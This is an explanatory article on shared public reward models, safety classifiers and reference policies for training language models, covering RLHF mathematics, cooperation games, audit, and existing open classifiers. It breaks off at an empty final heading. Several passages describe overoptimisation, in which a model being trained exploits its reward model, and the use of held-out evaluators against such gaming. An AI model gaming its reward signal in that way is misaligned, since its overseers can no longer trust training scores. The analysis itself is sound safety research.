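# Shared public reference models for safer AI training

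## What is a shared reference model, and where does it enter training?

A shared reference model is a reward model, safety classifier or reference policy that its makers publish and open to outside audit, and that several AI developers use to train their own systems. These systems are large language models, which produce text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers mostly build their own safety components for training. Each company writes its own rules about what its model should refuse, sets up its own judges to apply them, and chooses how much to publish about both. Supporters of sharing expect a common component to make safety training cheaper and its results easier to compare. Critics expect the same failures to appear across developers' models, whoever runs the component to gain control, and models to learn to satisfy the component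 instead of being safe. As of December 2026, no group of leading developers appears to have adopted a common reward model, so the subject is partly a proposal and partly a set of smaller practices that resemble it.

### The three kinds

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which developers then use to train another model. To build one, a developer collects comparisons: an annotator, human or AI, looks at two responses to the same prompt and picks the better. Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, of a course on training language models, gives the usual formula for the chance that the annotator prefers response $A$ to response $B$, which can be written as

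$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores that the reward model gives to the two responses. A gap of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that the annotator prefers the higher-scoring response. Only the gap matters, so a score means little unless it is compared with another score for the same prompt.

A safety classifier, or guard model, labels text as acceptable or harmful under a stated policy. Among the public classifiers that *TRACE* (2026) describes, Google's ShieldGemma detects four built-in categories (sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate, and harassment), so developers who adopted it would share a definition of harm. Another, from OpenAI, applies whatever policy the user supplies, so developers who adopted it could each keep their own definition.

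In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions. The language model being trained is the policy model, and its actions are the tokens it produces. Training penalises it for departing from a second, fixed model called the reference policy. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reference policy is usually a snapshot of the developer's own model after instruction tuning. A shared reference policy would replace that private snapshot with a public model.

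### Four places in the pipeline

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, traditionally in three steps: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example conversations, fitting a reward model, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. A shared model could be used to filter the data, supply the rewards, limit drift, and check the finished model. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection describes how it trained its first open-weight model, using a pipeline with components in all four of these roles. Reflection built nearly all of them in-house, so Beam is a good guide to what a shared model would have to do.

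Filtering comes first, with a classifier checking the candidate data and the developer dropping or redacting what it flags. Reflection filtered sexual material and sensitive personal information out of Beam's pretraining text, and left filters for individual harms to future models. It filtered again before fine-tuning. One model, with Reflection's safety policy in its prompt, wrote several candidate answers to each request. A judge model discarded those that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones, and another model rewrote the rest so that they no longer recited the policy. Reflection then trained on these answers without the policy in the prompt. Although this process used no reward, the judge model's criteria for harm carried over into the trained model. Rejection sampling is similar but uses a reward model to score many generated responses, and the developer fine-tunes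 on the best.

In reinforcement learning, the model answers a batch of prompts, a scorer rates the answers, and an update makes the highly rated ones more likely. For mathematics or code, the scorer can be a program that checks the result. No such program exists for safety, so developers need a learned judge. Beam's safety judge passed a response if it answered a harmless request or refused or redirected a harmful one. For jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's refusals), the judge also received the intent behind the attack, which made it more accurate.

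Developers usually mix a safety reward with a reward for helpfulness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common form as $R = \alpha R_{\text{helpful}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{safety}}$, with $\alpha$ typically between 0.6 and 0.8. Two companies could therefore use the same safety reward model but train towards noticeably different behaviour if one gave it 20% of the weight and the other gave it 40%.

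The danger specific to rewards is Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises it. In post-training this takes the form of overoptimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Reflection saw this with Beam's helpfulness reward. Under the first version of the recipe, the model's rating on separate in-house comparisons peaked early, then collapsed as the model exploited its reward model. Reflection's main defence was to collect new human ratings of the latest model's responses every two weeks.

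The third entry point is the limit on drift, normally a penalty that grows as the policy model moves away from the reference policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, also includes a reference policy in its formula. Beam's training used a stronger version of the idea. Reflection trained two specialists from the same starting model, one for reasoning and software tasks and one for safety and conversation, then merged them into a single model. During the merger, the new model wrote responses, and its only training signal was how far its token probabilities were from those of a frozen specialist. On safety prompts, that specialist was always the safety-trained one.

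Reflection's figures also show an alignment tax, the extra cost, delay or lost performance of making a model safe. During reinforcement learning, the safety specialist's rate of refusing or redirecting harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, and its rate of answering harmless ones fell by 10.5%. The merger partly reversed both changes, lowering the first rate by 4.4% and raising the second by 9.9%.

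The last step is to check the finished model. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones on Reflection's own safety tests. The outside firms Gray Swan and Irregular ran further tests before release, and a jury of three open-weight models from other developers graded the answers on several biology evaluations. Shared models are already quite common in this role. For instance, *GR-SAP* (2026) applied the public classifier WildGuard to models from four developers and found average rates of harmful answers from 0.6% for OLMo 2 to 37.25% for Mistral. A second public classifier, Llama Guard, showed the same trends.

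A model used only for checking does not shape what it checks. A training anchor is any fixed model that steers training, whether as a filter, reward or reference policy. A model that has served as an anchor is poorly suited to evaluating the result. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a safety reinforcement learning experiment that kept Qwen3Guard, the developers' own safety classifier, out of the safety evaluation to reduce the risk of gaming the metric. The experiment instead used WildGuard and a large general-purpose model as held-out evaluators, which are tests or judges kept out of training so that they can check the result independently. Developers can easily start optimising against a public classifier by accident, for example by training ten candidates and shipping the one it rates safest, even if the classifier never supplied a reward.

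### The objective and its solution

The penalty on drift uses the KL divergence, which measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution departs from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

In practice, a developer takes a prompt $x$, samples a response $y$ from the policy model $\pi$, computes the response's log-probability under $\pi$ and under the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and subtracts the second from the first. Averaged over many samples, the difference is zero if the two models behave identically. It is large when the policy model often produces text that the reference would hardly ever produce.

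Reinforcement learning with this penalty looks for the policy that maximises expected reward minus a charge for drift. In the notation of Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, with $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

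and it has exactly one solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\big(\beta \, r(x,y)\big)$$

The term $Z(x)$ only rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The proof is short. Multiply the objective by $\beta$ and gather the logarithms, and it becomes $\log Z(x) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*})$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions match, so the best available policy is $\pi^{*}$ itself. (Many texts, Lambert's included, put $\beta$ in front of the KL term and get $\exp(r/\beta)$. In that convention a large $\beta$ holds the model tightly, and in the one used here it holds it loosely.)

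Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt safely 70% of the time, safe answers get a reward of 1 and unsafe ones get 0, and $\beta$ is 2. The safe answer's weight becomes $0.7 \times e^{2} \approx 5.17$, and the unsafe answer's weight stays at $0.3 \times e^{0} = 0.3$. The weights add up to 5.47, so the trained model answers safely about $5.17 / 5.47 \approx 94.5\%$ of the time.

The policy stops at 94.5% safe answers because going higher would add more to the penalty for moving away from the reference than to the reward. At that point it is 0.19 nats from the reference, and the objective is $0.945 - 0.095 = 0.850$. A policy that always answered safely would get the full reward of 1, but it would be 0.36 nats away, and its objective would be only 0.822.

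The reference policy matters as much as the reward. With the same reward and the same $\beta$, but a reference that answers safely only 20% of the time, the trained model reaches about 65%. Two developers who share a reward model but keep their own reference policies can therefore end up with very different trained models. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) treats the reference policy as the prior, the reward as the evidence, and the trained model as an approximation of the updated belief. The paper also shows that maximising reward without the penalty collapses the model into a degenerate distribution.

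Real training only approximates this solution, and not every developer now includes the penalty. According to Lambert, most implementations with a learned reward still had one as of 2026. The penalty is becoming less common for models that work as agents, using tools over many steps. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert lists recent GLM and Kimi models among those trained without it, and *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes out the standard objective and then sets the penalty to zero. One reason is that rewards checked by a program are much harder to overoptimise than a reward model's scores. A shared reference policy would therefore fit easily into some current pipelines, but in others developers would have to restore a penalty they had chosen to remove.

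### What else developers can share

A shared benchmark is a common set of test prompts with a scoring method, and it enters only at the checking stage. One example is SORRY-Bench, which tests whether models refuse unsafe requests. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) ran it on successive versions of Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. In the branch built for direct answers, the share of unsafe responses fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, rose during preference training, and finished at 3.9%. The benchmark located the stage at which safety slipped, but it supplied no signal that could have corrected the problem.

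A written specification sets out how models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public example. Any developer could adopt its text but would still have to turn it into training data and judges, and two teams could do that quite differently. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that even within a single company, the path from specification to data to behaviour is largely unaudited.

Sharing a dataset is the closest thing to sharing a reference model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reused the published post-training data of Olmo 3, about 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs, for its own models. Christian and colleagues show that training on the same preference data does not guarantee the same reward model. They examined two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, starting from different base models. When the prompt asked for the greatest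 thing ever in one word, the model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom". Developers who share a dataset can therefore still get different scores depending on their choice of base model, while those who share a reward model get the same scores.

### Open weights, open data, open audit

A model can be public in several ways. If its weights are open, as Beam's are, anyone can download and run it. Some developers also release the training data, so outsiders can see what the model was trained on. The release described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is about as open as any developer's so far. It includes the data for every training stage, along with code, training logs and intermediate checkpoints.

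Open audit means that outsiders can examine both a model's behaviour and the record of how its makers produced it, and can publish what they find. Outsiders can do much of this with the weights alone. Christian and colleagues used only the weights to score every token in the vocabularies of ten reward models, and found that the models' values differed by base model. But to follow how such differences develop and persist, they had to train their own reward models under controlled conditions. Checking whether a reward model reflects the rules its makers announced would also require the instructions given to annotators, which Lambert notes labs normally keep private. A model with open weights can therefore still fall short of the definition of a shared reference model.

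Two further terms describe risks that appear only when many developers adopt the same model. Monoculture means that many developers or decision-makers rely on one model or component, so they may make the same errors. If a shared judge rates some type of dangerous answer as safe, every company that trains on its rewards reinforces that type of answer. Capture means that one party controls a common standard and bends it to its own interests. For example, a company that maintained the shared classifier could loosen the criteria for the one category that its own products kept failing.

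## Why would competing developers train on the same model?

Leading developers already have their own safety judges, so they would need a good reason to adopt a shared one and accept the risks of monoculture and capture. *On the Importance of Open Sourcing Reward Models*, posted on the forum LessWrong soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, argued that companies should publish the reward models they train on human feedback because this would make safety cheaper for everyone, including the company that published.

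### Three costs that sharing might cut

The post uses alignment researcher Jan Leike's breakdown of the alignment tax. A performance tax is any ability a model loses by becoming safer. A development tax is the researchers' time, computing power and annotators' pay that alignment work requires. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to make a pretrained model safe enough to release.

The saving on development is the most plausible benefit. A company that downloads a reward model doesn't have to recruit annotators or fit the model itself. The post's estimate of zero for the remaining cost of building it is too low, though, because reward models become outdated. Reflection had to collect new human ratings every two weeks once Beam learned to exploit its reward model. A free download saves the first round of annotation, but it saves later rounds only if someone keeps updating the model.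 According to the post, the publisher would also save money, because outsiders would contribute feedback much as programmers contribute code to open-source projects such as PyTorch.

Practitioners report duplicated work. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners in San Francisco in November 2024. It lists a lack of standardisation among the main obstacles to deploying open models safely, because teams build the same tools twice and the tools often don't work together, which adds time and cost. Developers who build on open models are affected most, since companies that sell access to closed models usually include some safeguards. Sharing a reference model would therefore probably benefit mainly smaller developers, and a leading company with working judges would gain less. The participants also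 wanted safety tools to be decentralised and culturally varied, which supports open tools in general more than it supports one common model.

A maintained reward model also shortens the time to deployment, because it is ready on the day the base model finishes training. For a company racing its competitors, the months saved could be worth more than the annotators' pay.

The claim about performance is more contentious. The post's author thought that an open project could gather expert ratings that no single company could. ChatGPT miscounted syllables in haiku, perhaps because few of its raters were poets who counted carefully, and a shortage of expert raters would be more serious for mathematical proofs or medical diagnoses. The author also suspected that alignment did not reduce performance at all, since human raters had preferred instruction-tuned models to models 100 times their size. *The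 case for a negative alignment tax*, another forum post, similarly argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made models' outputs less toxic, and that companies adopted it widely because it also made the models better at their tasks.

This evidence comes from training for helpfulness and safety together, so it doesn't show that the benefits of safety training alone would justify its cost. It is also an argument against publication, because the more a reward model improves a product, the more reason its owner has to keep it from rivals. The post's answer is that companies can still compete on computing power, proprietary data and skill at training large models. That seems plausible for a narrow safety classifier, because few customers would choose a product for its safety classifier. It is less plausible for a general reward model that determines how useful an assistant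 is.

### A place to audit

The post also argues that publishing a reward model would let people inspect its values. Many people could look for ways the reward breaks down while the stakes are still fairly low, and the public could see which values companies were training into their systems.

Lambert has argued for auditing in particular. In *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he called the reward model the only piece of the RLHF pipeline that researchers had never been able to examine in any substantive way. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, noted that people often described reward models as central to performance but published very little about their abilities, evaluation or training. A few months later, in Interconnects' *Stop "reinventing" everything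 to solve alignment*, Lambert argued that when something is called a model of human preferences, auditors should ask how it became one. A private reward model hides the choices behind it, including who labeled which responses, whether several people judged the same one, and whether they gave scores or rankings.

Reward models are also convenient to audit. An auditor can change one word of a response and see how far the score moves, but must sample a finished assistant many times to detect a small change in its tendencies. If several developers used the same reward model, one audit would cover the signal they all trained on, though not what each model learned from it, which also depends on the developer's reference policy and how much weight the developer gives to safety.

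### Would a public reward model be gamed?

One commenter on the post hesitantly disagreed with publishing the reward model. The commenter expected developers to overoptimise any public reward model, thought the backlash might undo the good, and suggested instead releasing the language models that careful companies had already trained on those rewards. The post's author took the worry to be that less competent organisations would overfit, and accepted this as an argument for also releasing the full model.

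The reader also worried that people who wanted a language model to repeat their ideas could tune their wording until a public reward model ranked it highly, even if the content was dishonest. Website owners already write pages to suit search engines in a similar way. A developer can reduce overoptimisation in its own training by stopping early or collecting new ratings, but it has much less control over what strangers write using the reward model.

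Another commenter suggested publishing a "training" reward model and keeping a "test" reward model hidden. This is the held-out evaluator with a common owner. Developers would train against the public model, and the owner would score the results with the hidden one. If the public score rose while the hidden score stalled or fell, the developer would know that training had gone wrong.

The suggestion is sensible, but it has drawbacks. If both rewards come from the same annotators and the same base model, they may well share errors, and a bad response that scores highly on one may score highly on the other. Developers would also learn something about the hidden model from each test result, so the owner would have to limit how often a company could submit. Outsiders can't inspect a hidden test, so the public would have to trust its owner, which gives up some of the openness that motivated the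 proposal. A later section covers the experimental evidence on how quickly models learn to exploit a public reward.

### A game with two developers

Even a good shared model might go unused. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, defines a public good as something that is available to everyone and that one party can use without leaving less for others. A published reward model fits the definition, and so does much of the safety it might produce. A company pays for its own precautions, but everyone, including its rivals, benefits if those precautions prevent a disaster. The paper argues that markets may therefore supply too little safety, with each company hoping to benefit from what the others spend.

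Suppose there are two developers. Each one that acts safely gives both of them a benefit of 3, and acting safely costs it 4. Sharing a reward model cuts that cost to 2.

| Cost of acting safely | Both safe | One safe | Neither safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (each builds its own tools) | 2 each | −1 for the safe developer, 3 for the other | 0 each |
| 2 (shared tools) | 4 each | 1 for the safe developer, 3 for the other | 0 each |

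If acting safely costs 4, a developer that does so gains only 3, whatever its rival does. So neither acts safely and both get 0, though each would get 2 if both did. If the cost is 2, the gain of 3 exceeds it, so both act safely without any promise or agreement. More generally, the dilemma exists when the cost is between 3, the benefit to the developer itself, and 6, the combined benefit to both, and sharing solves it by bringing the cost below 3.

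Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analysed this kind of game with general payoffs and identified five things that make cooperation more likely: trust that the other side will cooperate, a larger gain when both do, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for a company that exploits the other's cooperation, and a worse outcome when neither cooperates. Cheaper safety tools improve two of these payoffs. In the table, the payoff when both companies act safely rises from 2 to 4, and the payoff for acting safely alone rises from −1 to 1. Askell and colleagues also recommended that companies work together on safety research, agree on benchmarks and share datasets, and a shared reward model would add to that list.

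This argument depends heavily on the figure of 3 for a company's private benefit from being safe. That benefit comes from customers, liability law and regulation, and Askell and colleagues thought that these incentives were weaker in AI than in most industries. Customers can't easily tell how safe a model is, and many of the people it might harm never bought it. The private benefit may also shrink as more developers enter the industry. If making the whole industry safe is worth 6 to each company, each of two developers contributes 3 of that, but each of four contributes only 1.5, which is less than the cost of 2 even with the shared tools.

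### What cheaper tools don't fix

Sharing cuts the cost of building a safety tool, but not the performance lost by using it. In the game above, sharing works if building accounts for at least 2 of the original cost of 4. If building accounts for 0.5 and lost performance for 3.5, a free reward model still leaves the cost at 3.5, and neither developer acts. For example, safety training probably causes some of Beam's failures to answer harmless requests, and these would annoy customers just as much if the judge had been free.

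Customers can also leave, which makes trust matter. Keep the cost at 2, but suppose that a developer acting safely alone loses 2 in sales, of which its rival picks up 0.5. The lone safe developer now gets −1 and its rival 3.5, while both still get 4 if both act safely. If $p$ is the chance that the rival acts safely, then acting safely is the better choice when

$$4p - (1-p) > 3.5p, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

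Each developer is willing to act safely if it is fairly confident that the other will too. If the rival picked up all the lost sales, it would get 5 by cutting corners and only 4 by being safe, so the original dilemma would return.

Cheaper inputs can even reduce safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers who buy computing power and split it between performance and safety. In their model, $\alpha$ is how strongly safety responds to computing power, $\beta$ is how strongly performance does, and $\theta$ is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by $c$, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by $c^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.5, doubling the spending improves the odds by about 19% when $\theta$ is 0.5 and worsens them by about 16%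 when $\theta$ is 1.5. Among identical competitors, cheaper computing power increases safety only when $\theta$ is below $\alpha/\beta$.

A shared safety classifier should do better than cheap computing power, since it makes only safety less expensive. A general reward model that also improves the product is more doubtful. It would help developers who are behind to catch up, and in the model of Jensen and colleagues, subsidies that bring competitors closer together encourage them to cut corners when safety and performance conflict strongly. However, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a laboratory experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, reports that falling behind drove the unsafe choices. Helping developers who are behind could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, and neither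 paper tested a shared reward model.

A better safety tool also does not remove the prize for arriving first. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three labs racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. The scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full racing speed, as an illustration rather than an estimate. Making every lab use 25% of its computing power for safety, up from 5%, lowers the chance to 53.6%. A rule on the pace of research that applies to every lab lowers it to 4.1%. Even if a shared model helped as much as a fivefold increase in computing power for safety, which would be a remarkable success, the chance of catastrophe in this scenario would still be above 50%.

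Someone also has to build the shared model. Suppose building it costs 2, once, and using it costs each developer another 2. A developer that builds and publishes the model gets a benefit of 6 and pays 4, so it ends with 2, compared with 0 if nobody builds. In the theory of public goods, a party that gains enough to supply the good regardless of what others contribute is called a privileged group, and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that some powerful states may be in that position on AI safety. But a rival that pays only to use the model ends with 4, so each developer would rather wait for the other to build it. If they choose without consulting each other, the game has a symmetric equilibrium in which each builds half the time, so a quarter of the time nobody builds the model. Splitting the building cost would give each developer 3, but it requires an agreement. A later section covers funding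 and antitrust law.

### Checking that a developer used it

Outsiders can't easily check a company's claim that it trained on the shared reward model. They can score the finished model's answers with the public reward model, but high scores are weak evidence. A company could also get high scores by training with a private judge that has similar standards, or by generating several answers to each question and releasing only the best.

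The formula for the trained policy, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(\beta r)$, makes the difficulty exact. Outsiders can sample from the finished policy $\pi$ and can look up the public reward $r$, but they usually can't see the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For any finished model, there is always some reference that would make the company's claim true, namely the one proportional to

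$$\pi(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(-\beta\, r(x,y)\big)$$

Outsiders can't tell from a model's answers whether its developer used the shared reward. A model that answers safely 94.5% of the time may have started at 70% and trained on the shared reward with $\beta$ at 2, or it may have started at 94.5% and never used the shared reward. If a developer publishes its checkpoints, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3, outsiders can compare the model with its starting point, but most leading companies don't publish theirs.

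A developer's claim to have trained on the shared model can also be true even if that training barely affected the final product. The developer could give the shared reward 1% of the total weight, or train on it early and let later stages undo the effect. To catch this, an auditor would have to confirm that the training run used the published weights, check how much their score counted, and verify that the model on sale came from that run.

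Auditors rarely have such access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the lowest. It recommends the second level, where auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's word, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and according to the paper, neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. An auditor at the second level could probably catch a careless exaggeration about training, but not a determined lie.

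How much verification matters depends on which game the developers are in. If the shared model lowers the cost of safety enough to make it in each company's own interest, nobody needs to check. Verification matters in the version with departing customers, because evidence that a rival really uses the shared model would raise $p$ above two thirds. It also matters if part of a company's benefit comes from a reputation for safety, since a company could earn that reputation by falsely claiming to use the model. Askell and colleagues compare self-regulation by US nuclear operators with self-regulation by the chemical industry. Observers generally rate the nuclear scheme as more successful, possibly because a government regulator can monitor it and impose sanctions.

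Recent proposals for cooperation are mostly limited to testing and auditing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) comes closest to proposing a common model. Its list of ways for leading labs to collaborate includes building models together, but for safety evaluation and benchmarking rather than as a source of rewards. This use is easier to verify, because anyone with access to a shared evaluator and a finished model can rerun the test.

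The largest recent agreement among developers is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Gan adds that it sets no penalties. A company could adopt such measures and still train against its own private reward model.

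## Which public reward models, classifiers and benchmarks exist, and who uses them?

Meta, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI all publish safety classifiers, and other groups publish reward models. Most of these are free to download, so developers who wanted to share a reference model for training today would have many to choose from. It is much harder to find evidence that other developers train with them.

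### Classifiers with a built-in definition of harm

Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern for public guard models. Meta fine-tuned a language model on annotated examples to label a prompt or response against a list of risks. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi et al., 2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 accepts both images and text and returns a verdict of safe or unsafe with a category of harm. ShieldGemma works similarly, with its own categories. WildGuard also detects whether a response is a refusal. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a third verdict, "controversial", and has a version that labels a response token by token as another model generates it.

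These classifiers learned their definition of harm from labelled examples, so a developer who disagrees with it has to retrain the model. The definitions are also fairly coarse. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) counts roughly 9 to 14 categories in earlier open guard models and introduces a classifier with 46 written policies divided into 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, the developers generated harmless prompts with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent, so that the classifier couldn't succeed by spotting words like "weapon".

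The smaller version of HaloGuard, with only 0.8 billion parameters, had the best average score of any open guard model in its developers' comparison across seven benchmarks. It still wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The developers reviewed the failures and concluded that most of the apparent misses were labelling errors in the benchmarks. If so, the benchmarks are too noisy to rank the best classifiers reliably. HaloGuard labels only prompts, so a developer could use it to filter a training set but not to reward a model's answers.

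### A classifier that takes its policy as input

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy and the text to classify, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A games forum could use it to find posts about cheating, and later change the rule without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two versions, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Both have downloadable weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and deploy them. They are open versions of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments about whether content broke a policy.

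OpenAI's main accuracy test gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expert labels under all of them. Both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard beat gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI's much more general reasoning model at the time. They slightly outperformed every other model tested on a public moderation dataset from 2022, but were slightly behind gpt-5-thinking on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot queries. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) presents safety results for the models used as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against. Its multilingual results also come from chat, so they don't show how accurately the models classify text in other languages.

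OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate than its model, especially for complex risks. The model is also slow and needs a lot of computing power, so internally OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content worth a closer look. In some launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing power. These computing demands would matter even more in reinforcement learning, where a judge may have to score many answers to every prompt.

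Developers who wanted a common standard from gpt-oss-safeguard would also have to share a policy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) released policies they could share, written as prompts for the model. These cover six risks for teenagers, including graphic violence, harmful body ideals and romantic roleplay. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, one of the organisations that advised on the policies, called them a "safety floor". OpenAI says they don't include everything in its own internal rules. It also encourages developers to adapt them, so developers who start from the same text could have different policies within months.

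### ROOST and the child-safety classifier

OpenAI published those policies through ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that builds and distributes free safety software. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox formed ROOST in February 2025 with $27 million. ROOST worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard for months. On the day of the release, ROOST also launched the ROOST Model Community, where people who use open safety models can compare results and send feedback to the models' makers.

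ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes gpt-oss-safeguard as a permanent shared resource that nobody can withdraw. That is true of weights people have already downloaded, but the release doesn't oblige anyone to keep the model up to date.

*Open Collaboration in Action* (Chang, Jernite and Shen) describes a hackathon in December 2025 with 75 participants. One team gave gpt-oss-safeguard controversial statements without any policy, to see which ones it would call good by default. Another tested policies and prompts in languages other than English for humanitarian work. Both tests would matter to anyone considering training on the model, and open weights let the community run such audits without OpenAI's permission.

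OpenAI's next release through ROOST was much less open. On 16 November 2026 it launched a classifier that estimates whether an image contains child sexual abuse material, including material investigators have not seen before. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that vetted organisations can use it for free through OpenAI's API, by sending images to a model that OpenAI runs. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) states that applicants must have a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that helped OpenAI build the classifier. ROOST's free software, Coop, provides tools for both.

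The restrictions exist partly because possessing such images is a crime in most countries, so OpenAI could not realistically publish its training data. It published a model card, which ROOST calls the first for any classifier of this kind. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Reviewers would then look at far fewer innocent pictures, and a flagged image would be about $1/0.52 \approx 1.9$ times as likely to show abuse.

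The model card also shows that the classifier misses more abusive images of Black children. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the main signal detected 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Its miss rate was therefore two and a half to four times as high. Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for disclosing the gap, and note that no one can tell whether competing classifiers are any better, because their makers publish nothing comparable. (Two of the five authors have ties to ROOST, which is helping to distribute the tool.) Outsiders can criticise the published results, but they can't download the model or repeat the test on the same images, so this free, well-documented service still falls short of open audit.

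### Open reward models and what they start from

A reward model normally begins as somebody else's language model. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, ranked reward models in June 2025, and the top one was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The AI company Skywork made it from Meta's Llama 3.1, a model family from 2024. A year later, *Skill-RM* (2026) compared its own system with several public reward models on three benchmarks, and found that Skywork's model was still very close to the top:

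| Reward model | Starting model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-RM | Qwen3.5-27B | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3 8B | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Llama 3.1 70B | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |

Unlike the others, Skill-RM has a general language model carry out an evaluation procedure instead of training a model to output a single score. It used a starting model more than three times as large as Skywork's and scored less than a point higher on average. Larger models don't always score higher, since INF-ORM is almost nine times as large as Skywork's best model but scored lower on all three benchmarks.

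Many public reward models share base models or training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined five, four of which descend from Llama or Mistral. INF-ORM's training data also came from an earlier Skywork dataset of 80,000 comparisons, with GPT-4o labels showing how much better each preferred response was. A developer who chose INF-ORM over Skywork's reward model for variety would get another Llama model trained on Skywork's comparisons.

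### What reward benchmarks measure

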